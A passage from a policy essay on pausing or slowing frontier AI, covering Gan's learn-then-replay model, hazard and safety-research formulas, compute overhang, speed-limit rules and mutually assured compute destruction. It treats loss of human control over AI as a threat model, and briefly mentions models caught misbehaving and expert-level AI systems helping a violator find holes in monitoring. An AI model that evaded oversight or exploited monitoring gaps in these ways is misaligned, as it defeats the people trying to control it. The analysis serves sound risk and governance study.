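### Where the two cases part

Binder's and Bostrom's formulas are so similar that their results are easy to compare. The table gives the best waiting time if launching today would carry a 20 percent risk.

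| What a year of delay costs | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes (Binder) | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| The deaths of 0.76% of people (about the present world rate) | Launch at once | About 10 years | About 4 years |
| The deaths of 2.5% of people (Bostrom) | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |

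The middle row uses Bostrom's formula with a lower death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5 percent a year because a constant rate at that level gives people 40 more years on average. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The current rate is lower because most people are young, and most of their deaths are decades away. Whether to wait another year depends on how many people will die in that year, and Bostrom's rate overstates this about threefold. With the lower rate, and allowing for people to age, the eight-month wait becomes about ten years.

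For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, long waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is better, and if it improves very quickly, a long wait is unnecessary. For someone who counts only humanity's survival, even slow progress can justify waiting for decades, because the background danger is so small.

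Present risk matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. Assuming Bostrom's death rate and 10 percent yearly progress in both cases, someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should launch today, while someone who puts it at 50 percent should wait more than nine years.

How people value the future can matter even more, though the changes are modest within Bostrom's framework. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years, but if life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. Including future generations makes a far bigger difference, because extinction would then also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Even a slightly better chance of avoiding it would justify a delay of several years. Bostrom made this point in 2003, but his 2026 paper deliberately considers only people alive now.

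In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that a count of life-years leaves out how much living people care about their children's lives and about the world not ending. Bostrom agreed that people care about these things, but answered that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He also argued that governments and voters give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. Societies may make decisions this way, but that doesn't show that they are right to do so.

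Developers can change the rate of safety progress more than any of these other quantities. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. In Bostrom's formulas, risk can fall as time passes, but in practice it falls only if people use the time and the chips for safety work. A laboratory that stopped training and gave all its spare compute to customers would face most of the drawbacks of waiting and learn little that made the next model safer.

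## Learning first and catching up later with more compute

A laboratory could instead put all its compute into safety research for a year, then follow its original model-building schedule one year late. Gan shows that building the models would then take a much smaller share of its compute, because its stock of chips keeps growing during the delay. The laboratory would stay a year behind, but it would have far more compute left for safety research or customers while it built the same models.

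### The model

Gan models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Compute grows at a steady rate, and capability advances faster when more of that compute goes to research:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × e^(*Gt*)

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

Safety research builds up knowledge, which scales down the hazard of every later model:

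d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *σ* × *y*(*s*)

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Months since AI fully automated coding | The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed |
| *K*, *K*₀ | Compute at time *t* and at the start | Grows eightfold in 18 months |
| *G* | Growth rate of compute | 0.116 a month, which doubles compute every six months |
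| *F* | Capability | 0 at the start of the takeoff period, 1 at the end |
| *x*, *s* | Shares of compute for capability research and safety research; customers get the rest | 50 and 5 percent at full speed |
| *φ*(*F*) | How productive research is with AI of capability *F* | Rises tenfold |
| *ε* | Research elasticity | ½ |
| *S* | Safety knowledge | 0 at the start |
| *a* | Productivity of safety research | Unknown; 1 is the value Gan fits |
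| *σ* | Monthly growth of *S* when *a* = 1 and *s* = 5 percent | 0.086 |
| *y*(*s*) | How much faster *S* grows with a larger safety share | 1 at 5 percent, 2.74 at 100 percent |
| *h*(*F*), *k*(*F*) | State hazard per month and step hazard per unit of capability, before any safety knowledge | Equal contributions at full speed |

Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to *S* halves the hazard. Extra compute speeds up safety research only modestly. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no compute of its own and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so multiplying that share by 20 makes learning 2.74 times as fast.

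Most of the other numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". In its scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. If the government capped the risk each company could take, that chance would fall to around 40 percent.

To turn that drop into a figure for safety research, Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant and 5 percent of it used for safety. For the risk to be 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months cut the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018. The resulting total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

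This probably attributes too much of the benefit to research. The AI Futures Project expected part of it to come from other measures, such as monitoring models more closely and withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. The project also wanted most of the slowing to come late in the takeoff period.

The danger in the scenario also comes late. Research speeds up 28-fold over 18 months, so the laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. The monthly hazard is only 0.0047 when the takeoff period begins, but by the time it finishes the figure has reached 1.20, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

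### Repeating the schedule with a smaller share

Let *u* be the number of months since a laboratory started its development schedule. A laboratory that starts at once and gives research a share *x*₀ of its compute uses *x*₀*K*(*u*) at that stage. If it starts *τ* months late, it has more compute at the same stage:

*K*(*τ* + *u*) = *K*₀ × e^(*G*(*τ* + *u*)) = e^(*Gτ*) × *K*(*u*)

To do the same amount of research, it needs a share *x* for which

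*x* × e^(*Gτ*) × *K*(*u*) = *x*₀ × *K*(*u*), so *x* = *x*₀ × e^(−*Gτ*)

The late laboratory starts from the same capability and has the same research compute at every stage, so it reaches every milestone exactly *τ* months late. This holds for any research elasticity and any speedup of research from AI, because both are the same for the two laboratories at each stage.

In the scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a year's delay cuts research's share of compute from 50 to 12.5 percent. The laboratory then has 87.5 percent of a stock four times as large left for everything else, which is seven times as much compute as it would have had at the same stage without the delay. A six-week delay, as long as the one Anthropic announced, would cut research's share to about 43 percent.

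Gan calls the resulting policy "learn-then-replay". For *τ* months, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research, and capability stays constant. It then repeats the full-speed schedule with the smaller research share and divides the rest between safety and customers. Gan compares this to mountaineers who get used to the altitude at base camp before climbing on the usual timetable.

The learning phase adds little danger in the scenario because the first model is nearly harmless. Its hazard while capability is constant is 0.00235 a month, so a year adds less than 0.03.

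### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows down AI development might want to promise a risk ceiling and a deadline. The risk ceiling caps the hazard per month. Gan sets it at 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, which is close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. The deadline limits how late any capability milestone may arrive, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake at any point. Gan allows a delay of 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. China is only four to eight months behind in capability, but it would progress more slowly without new American models and methods to learn from.

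Whether a government can keep both promises depends on *a*, the unknown productivity of safety research. Gan finds a minimum in four steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory must therefore build up *S* to at least ln 57 ≈ 4.05, which is 5.8 halvings of the hazard.
2. With all its compute on safety, it adds at most 0.236 × *a* a month. At *a* = 1, each halving takes 2.9 months.
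3. The takeoff period must therefore last at least 4.05 ÷ (0.236 × *a*) = 17.2 ÷ *a* months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. Both promises can hold only if 17.2 ÷ *a* ≤ 30, so *a* must be at least 0.57.

If productivity is below 0.57, no rule works, however the government arranges pauses and slowdowns. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because this minimum assumes that all compute goes to safety for 30 months, which would leave none to develop the models. It also leaves out step hazard.

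With learn-then-replay, both promises can definitely hold if *a* is at least 0.69. At the end of the schedule, step hazard equals state hazard, so the laboratory needs one more halving, for a total of *S* = 4.74. If it learns for a year and then puts all its spare compute into safety, it builds up 2.83 × *a* in the first year and 4.02 × *a* in the following 18 months. Together these reach 4.74 when *a* is 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any rule works.

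| Policy | Months of learning | Later shares for research, safety and customers | Lowest *a* that keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe at *a* = 1 | Customer value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 50, 5, 45% | – | 75% | 0 |
| All spare compute on safety | 12 | 12.5, 87.5, 0% | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Usual safety share after learning | 12 | 12.5, 5, 82.5% | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
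| Cheapest version that works at *a* = 1 | 7.5 | 21, 40.1, 38.9% | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy that puts all spare compute into safety leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but the 75 percent assumes *a* = 1. If safety research were weaker, the full-speed risk would also be higher, reaching 93.5 percent at *a* = 0.5.

The ceiling alone would allow much more risk than these figures show. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The policies leave far less risk because they keep the hazard well under the ceiling until near the end.

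In the safest version, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the first two years' value but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because better models and more compute make the later years worth far more. In the 7.5-month version, customers get nothing for 7.5 months and then a little under 40 percent of compute, and they lose about half of the first two years' value. This version uses only 7.5 months of the lead, while the 12-month version uses all of it before development resumes.

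If a government could establish that the productivity of safety research is at least Gan's fitted value, rather than only 0.69 times that value, the cost over five years would drop from 13 percent to 4.1 percent. Measuring this productivity more accurately would therefore be valuable even if it revealed no new way to make models safer.

### Does early knowledge protect later models?

Learning first depends on early knowledge keeping its value. Gan finds that if half of it is lost by the end of the takeoff period, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at the fitted value.

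Knowledge from weaker models may well lose value in this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were so simple that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks that today's models are good enough to learn from and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But the same objection could apply during the takeoff period if AI that automates coding turns out to be a poor guide to AI that beats top experts.

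The AI Futures Project favours slowing down late, partly because smarter AI could help with safety research. Bostrom likewise wanted the pause to come just after the most capable system becomes available. Gan's formula for the value of a short pause explains why an early one can still be better:

hazard saved per month of pause = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard per month of standing still. At the start, with the usual safety share, a one-month pause reduces hazard by a net 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. As the laboratory advances, less hazard remains ahead and standing still becomes more dangerous, so from month 15.9 a pause adds more risk than it removes.

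The case for waiting is strongest if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge is lost. A 12-month pause then works best if it starts at month 9.2, which cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points. Starting immediately still cuts it by 44.8 points, so a government that is unsure which case it faces loses little by pausing early. Neither pause would keep the scenario's ceiling.

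### Compute that grows whatever the rule

The replay needs compute to keep growing at the same rate during the delay, but customers help pay for that growth. A laboratory with no customers for 30 months would have to pay for its compute contracts from savings or new investment. It would struggle to order more chips, and without them it would not have the spare compute the policy relies on. The 7.5-month version is much easier to finance. A rule could also speed up compute growth, as Gan notes, because a laboratory limited to a small research share might buy more chips to regain its speed.

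Slower compute growth does little harm to safety in this model because extra compute has only a weak effect on safety research. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the research share after a year's delay would be 25 percent, and learn-then-replay would need a productivity of about 0.72 instead of 0.69. With no growth, it would need about 0.78. (Both figures follow from Gan's formulas with the 18-month takeoff period held fixed.) Slower growth would affect customers more, since they would share a smaller surplus.

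A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep but can increase customers' losses. When Gan doubles the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but under the safest version customers would get nothing for four years and lose 43 percent of five-year value.

### When the risk is lower than 75 percent

The 75 percent risk is a judgement, and many forecasters give lower figures. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent does not change the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69.

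This is weaker evidence than it looks that the result does not depend on the risk, because Gan also lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. At a 10 percent risk, the ceiling is 0.0037 a month instead of 0.0492. The hazard must still fall by the same factor, so the laboratory needs just as much safety knowledge.

A government that believed the risk was 10 percent might reasonably keep the original ceiling. The same formulas would then give lower thresholds of about 0.21 and 0.32. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should therefore expect the two promises to be much easier to keep, unless they also insist on a stricter ceiling.

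### If the laboratory does not follow the plan

Gan assumes the laboratory obeys the rule, but after a year of learning it would have strong reasons not to. If it went back to spending half its compute on capability research, it would finish the takeoff period about five months late instead of twelve. To prevent this, someone would have to hold it to an eighth of its compute just as its rivals were catching up.

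Inspectors would also have to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and a laboratory knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. Even a small overlap would undermine the learning year, when capability is not supposed to advance. In Gan's example, where a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, a laboratory using all its compute for safety would still advance at about 63 percent of full speed.

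The ceiling is even harder to enforce, because nobody can observe a hazard directly. Outside assessors would have to estimate the hazard for models that do not exist yet, and companies would pressure them to estimate low.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In Gan's model, the government commits to the whole schedule in advance, even though it will learn more about safety research along the way. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that changes as evidence arrives.

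In their model, a company raises the level of a technology over time and cannot lower it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at first. People learn partly by doing, because a higher level reveals more of the technology's effects, and partly by waiting, because some side effects take time to show. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. But it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so it tends to raise the level too fast.

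Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose itself, given the information it has. The company can choose any level up to the cap, which changes as new information comes in.

They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst case than the cap, whatever the company privately knows and however strong its bias towards speed. If the company knows nothing extra, no rule can do better than the regulator's own preferred path. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Since it is biased towards speed, society would also want to hold back if it had the information that led the company to do so.

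Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A rule that charged companies less the closer they came to the cap, for example, would push a company upwards even when its private knowledge gave it reason to stop, and the regulator would later do better to remove that incentive. Gan's policy has no such protection, because a new government could end the learning year early or extend it.

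Learn-then-replay can be written as a speed limit in which the cap stays at *F* = 0 for 12 months and then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. In an adaptive version, the government could let development resume after 7.5 months instead of 12 if it found during the first months that safety research was as productive as Gan's fitted value.

But a cap on capability doesn't control what the company does with its chips. In Gan's model, a company that stopped advancing its capability and gave all its compute to customers would build up safety knowledge less than a fifth as fast as one that put all its compute into safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, but in their model the chance of this depends on the date and the level of the technology, not on how much research anyone does.

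Their model also doesn't include a rival, so the only downside of waiting is that the benefits arrive later. But a government with a 12-month lead over a rival might conclude from the evidence that it needs a lower cap than it could adopt without losing that lead.

Speed limits of some kind have since entered the political debate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for legislation, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their guarantee covers what the company knows and wants, but the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, which for AI is as uncertain as the productivity of safety research.

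## Whether unused capacity makes later progress dangerously fast

If a rule like Gan's lapsed at the end of the learning year, a laboratory could immediately use its accumulated compute for capability research. Many opponents of a pause expect something like this, arguing that a pause only delays progress, which then arrives faster than it otherwise would have. This is the worry about overhang, a term with several meanings.

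### Three meanings of overhang

The oldest meaning of "overhang" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By the time someone writes the software for human-level AI, there may already be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies at high speed. A milder version exists today, because training a model takes far more chips than running it. According to a comment on Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang*, GPT-4 probably trained on about 10,000 processors and runs on about eight, so the processors that trained it could run about 1,250 copies. This gap widens as models grow. Tripling a model's size takes about nine times as much compute to train, because a larger model also needs more data, but only about three times as much to run.

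Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" to mean how much leading laboratories could quickly scale up their training runs if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Since runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, this depends mostly on how many chips a laboratory can use at once.

An overhang of methods can also exist, when researchers know of better algorithms, or could soon find them, but have not used them in a large model. Magic's roughly fiftyfold saving on computing suggests that such an overhang can be large.

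A policy can widen one of these gaps without changing another. For example, a cap on the size of training runs lets chips accumulate for a later, larger run, but a laboratory can still run as many copies of its existing model as its chips allow. Society therefore at least gets used to the danger from running many copies as that danger grows.

### From *Superintelligence* to the pause debate

Bostrom's book gave hardware overhang as a reason to expect a sudden takeoff. If software is the last missing piece, nobody has to wait for chips once it arrives. In February 2023, OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that developing human-level AI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower, because less of a compute overhang would have built up by then. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more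 powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Overhang became a standard objection to the letter.

OpenAI's argument is strongest if people stop improving models while chips keep improving. If people work steadily on both and human-level AI takes longer to arrive, the gap between chips and models need not grow. Buying chips as fast as possible also adds to the supply of hardware, so the argument now counts against OpenAI's own huge orders as well as against a pause.

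By 2026, people who favour slowing down had come to share this worry. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave much compute unused for capability research, and that this "dry tinder" could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved.

Written out as premises, the case against a pause is:

1. Hardware keeps improving and accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause ends suddenly, or someone evades it.
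3. Progress then catches up to its old trend.
4. The faster progress does more harm than the pause did good.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Would chips keep accumulating?

The stock of compute would almost certainly keep growing during a short pause, because laboratories have already ordered most of the capacity that will open in the next year or two. If it kept growing 2.5- to fourfold a year, there would be 16 to 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause as at the start. If researchers also kept improving their methods threefold a year, each chip could do 27 times as much useful work, for a combined gain of about 400- to 1,700-fold.

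Those figures are based on the assumption that a pause would not affect investment, which becomes less plausible the longer the pause lasts. Frontier AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips. If laboratories could not build stronger models, lenders would finance fewer sites, chip makers would have less reason to develop new generations, and fewer people would enter the field.

On the other hand, customers would still want the models that already exist, and serving them takes chips. A cap on only the largest training runs would probably leave most demand for chips in place for several years, and research on making existing models cheaper to run would continue. A ban on all capability research, if people expected it to last ten years, would slow hardware development much more. The premise is therefore strongest for the short, partial pauses that governments are most likely to adopt.

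### Would the pause end suddenly?

A compute limit creates a danger from overhang only if it ends or someone evades it. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit could end suddenly. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a surprising advance by a foreign rival. Laboratories might also move abroad or train in secret. Secret training is easier when the threshold is low, because far more runs exceed 10^20 operations than 10^26, which makes them harder for inspectors to monitor.

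Domestic rules rarely end suddenly. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposes it has had time to shrink. When a ban does end, some restrictions tend to remain. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after the Asilomar conference in 1975, but under stricter guidelines than any in force before the halt.

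International agreements are more fragile. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension. A US-only slowdown might end quickly too, because the AI Futures Project recommends that the US speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The reversal would be sudden and would come when everyone was in a hurry.

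### Would progress catch up?

Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of a pause. In one, the achievable level of capability keeps rising during the pause, and laboratories jump to that level when it ends. In the other, a one-year pause delays all later progress by one year. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

One of his tests is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If methods improve threefold a year, the same chips would have been about 1/240 as effective for training in 2018 as in 2023. Hardware alone would have recovered only a small part of the lost progress. How much laboratories could catch up after a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the pause also stops work on methods.

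Laboratories also learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations will go better if its developers did one of 10^27 the year before. Stronger models bring in revenue, attract researchers, generate user data and help with research. A laboratory that pauses loses some of these benefits, so it should expect to resume below the old trend.

Other technologies offer few examples of a full catch-up. The land speed record comes closest. It rose steadily from 1920 until the Second World War stopped attempts in 1939, then barely rose until 1963, when a car powered by a jet engine, a technology developed for aircraft in the meantime, broke it. The record then rose rapidly for two years, but it never quite reached the pre-war trend and then stalled again. Few people were trying, and the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more people and money in the field,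 someone might have fitted a jet engine much earlier.

The capacity of optical cables also levelled off and then jumped back to its old trend, but the technology itself caused the delay, because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and fully reversed the ban in 1933, but Americans drank less afterwards than they had before the ban. This does not suggest that stored-up industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper, although good data on production costs are lacking.

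None of these technologies had a main input that grew several-fold a year, so they are weak evidence about AI. OpenAI may be a closer case, if the LessWrong contributor gw is right that the company's sudden pretraining gains in early 2026 came from clearing a backlog. That would show that catch-up growth can happen in AI, but OpenAI kept its staff, customers and research throughout, and a laboratory might lose some of each during a legal pause.

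### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan calculates what happens when a laboratory in his takeoff scenario pauses for 12 months, learns nothing about safety, and then returns to spending half its compute on capability research. If the laboratory would have reached some capability level at month *t*₀, after a pause it reaches that level at month *t*₁, where

e^(*γt*₁) = e^(*γt*₀) + *C*, and *C* = e^(*γz*) × (e^(*γδ*) − 1)

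Here *z* is the month when the pause starts, *δ* is its length, and *γ* is the rate at which growing compute speeds up research (0.058 per month in the scenario). For a 12-month pause at the start, *C* is 1.

The laboratory finishes the takeoff period at month 23.2 instead of month 18, so it makes up 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. It covers the earliest levels twice as fast as it would have without a pause and the last ones 1.35 times as fast. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, with the takeoff period otherwise unchanged, the laboratory would make up only 4.4 months. Gan's model therefore falls between Stein-Perlman's two, although it assumes the laboratory keeps all its staff and its compute grows as before.

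The effect on risk has two parts:

change in hazard = (months of pause × hazard of the model in use) − state hazard saved by passing later levels faster

Waiting 12 months with the nearly harmless first model adds 0.028. Faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level. The net change of −0.173 lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent.

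This nearly reverses the usual argument, because the accumulated compute is the only reason the pause helps. Without it, the laboratory would go through the same takeoff a year later, and the pause would add 0.028 of hazard.

The result depends on pausing early. The risk that a pause avoids changes fairly little with its start date, but the risk during the pause grows with the capability of the model in use. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, when that model's hazard is about 0.022 a month, nearly ten times the initial hazard. A later pause raises the risk. If all models were equally dangerous, a pause at any date would raise the risk, because people would live with the same monthly danger for longer.

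### When speed itself is dangerous

Gan assumes that step hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress, so faster progress leaves the total hazard unchanged. People who worry about overhang usually believe instead that two advances in one month are more dangerous than the same two a month apart. Researchers would have less time to test the first model before the second arrived, and a laboratory might train the second before anyone noticed what was wrong with the first.

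Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent *ζ* can represent this. If step hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to the power *ζ*, then crossing a capability level *r* times as fast multiplies the total step hazard at that level by *r*^(*ζ* − 1). The table applies this to Gan's pause at the start of takeoff. The first row is his result, and the others come from extending his formulas.

| How step hazard grows with speed | Added while waiting | State hazard saved | Step hazard added | Net change | Risk of catastrophe |
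|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*ζ* = 1) | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0 | −0.173 | 70% |
| To the power 1.64 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.173 | 0 | 75% |
| With the square (*ζ* = 2) | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.287 | +0.114 | 78% |

Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI, so it is unclear from the scenario whether an empty pause helps or hurts. In these three cases, it changes a 75 percent risk by at most five percentage points in either direction.

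What researchers learn during the pause can matter more. The faster takeoff leaves them about seven fewer months to learn while the laboratory is developing stronger models. If hazard grows with the square of speed, they would have to learn as much during the pause as they normally do in seven or eight months to keep the risk from rising. At the usual safety share, they learn 12 months' worth in a 12-month pause, which still lowers the risk substantially. If the laboratory gives all its compute to customers, Gan's learning rate implies that researchers learn only six months' worth, and the pause raises the risk slightly.

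So a pause can be worthwhile even if it does not prevent an overhang. It also delays any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. But anyone who thinks only the last stretch before superintelligence is useful for safety research has a stronger objection, because a pause can shorten that stretch. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory takes 2.9 months to cover the upper half of the capability range without a pause and 2.1 months after one.

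### Ten years of stockpiled chips

A one-year pause only quadruples compute in Gan's scenario. Far more would build up under the long agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They limit dangerous software progress in the meantime but keep building data centres, because more compute lets them run large numbers of AI workers and use safer, less efficient methods.

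Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast a takeoff could be if the deal collapsed. In its calculation, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast), and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

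Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a less extreme figure in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, saying that a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

These numbers depend heavily on how much compute is assumed to speed up research. A fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a research elasticity of about 0.7. With Gan's elasticity of 0.5, the takeoff would last about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Some research also takes time however many chips a laboratory has. A reply to the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, extra compute cannot make it finish sooner. If such waiting makes up a tenth of a one-year takeoff, even a 625-fold speed-up of everything else would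 leave a takeoff of 37 days.

Five weeks would still be an alarmingly short time for governments to react. With more compute, more companies and countries could also start a takeoff. Unused algorithms also accumulate, because under the plan researchers publish new ones even when the countries agree not to use them. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once.

The prospect of a quick win could itself cause a pause agreement to collapse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause but can each advance in secret. As compute grows, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9.

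How much this should count against a long pause depends on how dangerous takeoff would be without one. Forethought observes that if a normal takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if the normal risk is 10 percent because a compute shortage would keep takeoff slow, removing the shortage could do great harm.

### Building fewer chips or releasing them slowly

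The most direct remedy is to build fewer chips. Forethought leans towards banning new compute and chip factories at first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. One reason is that a ban is easier to reverse than a buildout. Governments can add hardware later if they need it, though this takes time. Reversing a buildout would mean destroying factories and data centres worth enormous sums.

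The drawback is that progress through software may be harder to make safe. Developers with little compute may turn to smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can follow, instead of the large models they could use with plenty of compute, which write out their reasoning in words people can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and a hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner a much greater advantage if everyone else has few. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

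Governments could instead let chips accumulate but control how quickly laboratories may use them for frontier work. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually, rather than one that holds for years and then disappears. Plan A includes a ceiling on capability that the United States and China raise together. Gan's replay similarly caps the share of compute that goes to capability research. These limits work only while someone enforces them, so they prevent a jump when a pause ends as planned, but not when an agreement breaks down.

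Moving the chips to inference makes a pause cheaper but doesn't remove the overhang, because a company can quickly move them back. The AI Futures Project notes that a company limited to serving customers could also use the pause to find cheaper ways to run its models or to generate training data for its next run. The project proposes refitting data centres so they can run models but not train them, mainly to make an international pause easier to verify. If that refit were slow to undo, it would also reduce the overhang.

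### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on a more drastic safeguard against a sudden breakdown. Each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, returning both to roughly the compute they had before it.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this. New American chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone found a way round the codes, the United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. Either country could then seize or destroy the other's chips without firing missiles at the other's home territory. Kokotajlo wants this step to be serious enough that neither country would take it lightly, but unlikely to start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for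 other countries willing to accept the data centres in return for money or influence.

Forethought sees three weaknesses:

- **Detection:** the other country must notice a violation within days, before a takeoff finishes or the violator copies its new model elsewhere. Millions of expert-level AI systems could help the violator look for holes in the monitoring.
- **Speed:** the violator could secretly disable the shutdown codes or send troops to defend its data centres. If Europe also caught up, the United States might need China's help to destroy European chips.
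- **Willingness:** a country that destroys its rival's chips must expect to lose its own.

Forethought's main worry is that neither country would be willing to retaliate if the other broke the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, but here that reluctance would protect the violator. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. But both countries would also have pre-deal chips stored out of each other's reach, so destroying all the newer chips would leave China with only a tenth as much compute as the United States and a worse chance of winning the race that followed. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and the robots that could replace them. China would lose its own factories and robots in return, and by then these would make up most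 of the physical economy.

One possible fix is to let AI systems carry out the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone checked it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes a related danger that exists even with people in charge. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike and retaliate, but these data centres would be exposed and valuable. In a crisis, each country might feel it had to use its compute quickly or lose it.

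The AI Futures Project considers such a mechanism less important for a slowdown within one country. It expects domestic pacing to gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could last for decades and leave far more compute unused.

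## Dividing capacity among customers, safety and capability research

A laboratory that slows capability research can move the freed compute to customers or safety research instead of leaving chips idle. A laboratory that is still advancing the frontier has no freed compute, so it must take any extra compute for safety from customers or capability research. Which one it chooses affects both risk and how much customers lose.

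### What the accounts show

Gan reports that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. The figure comes from the company's stock-market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

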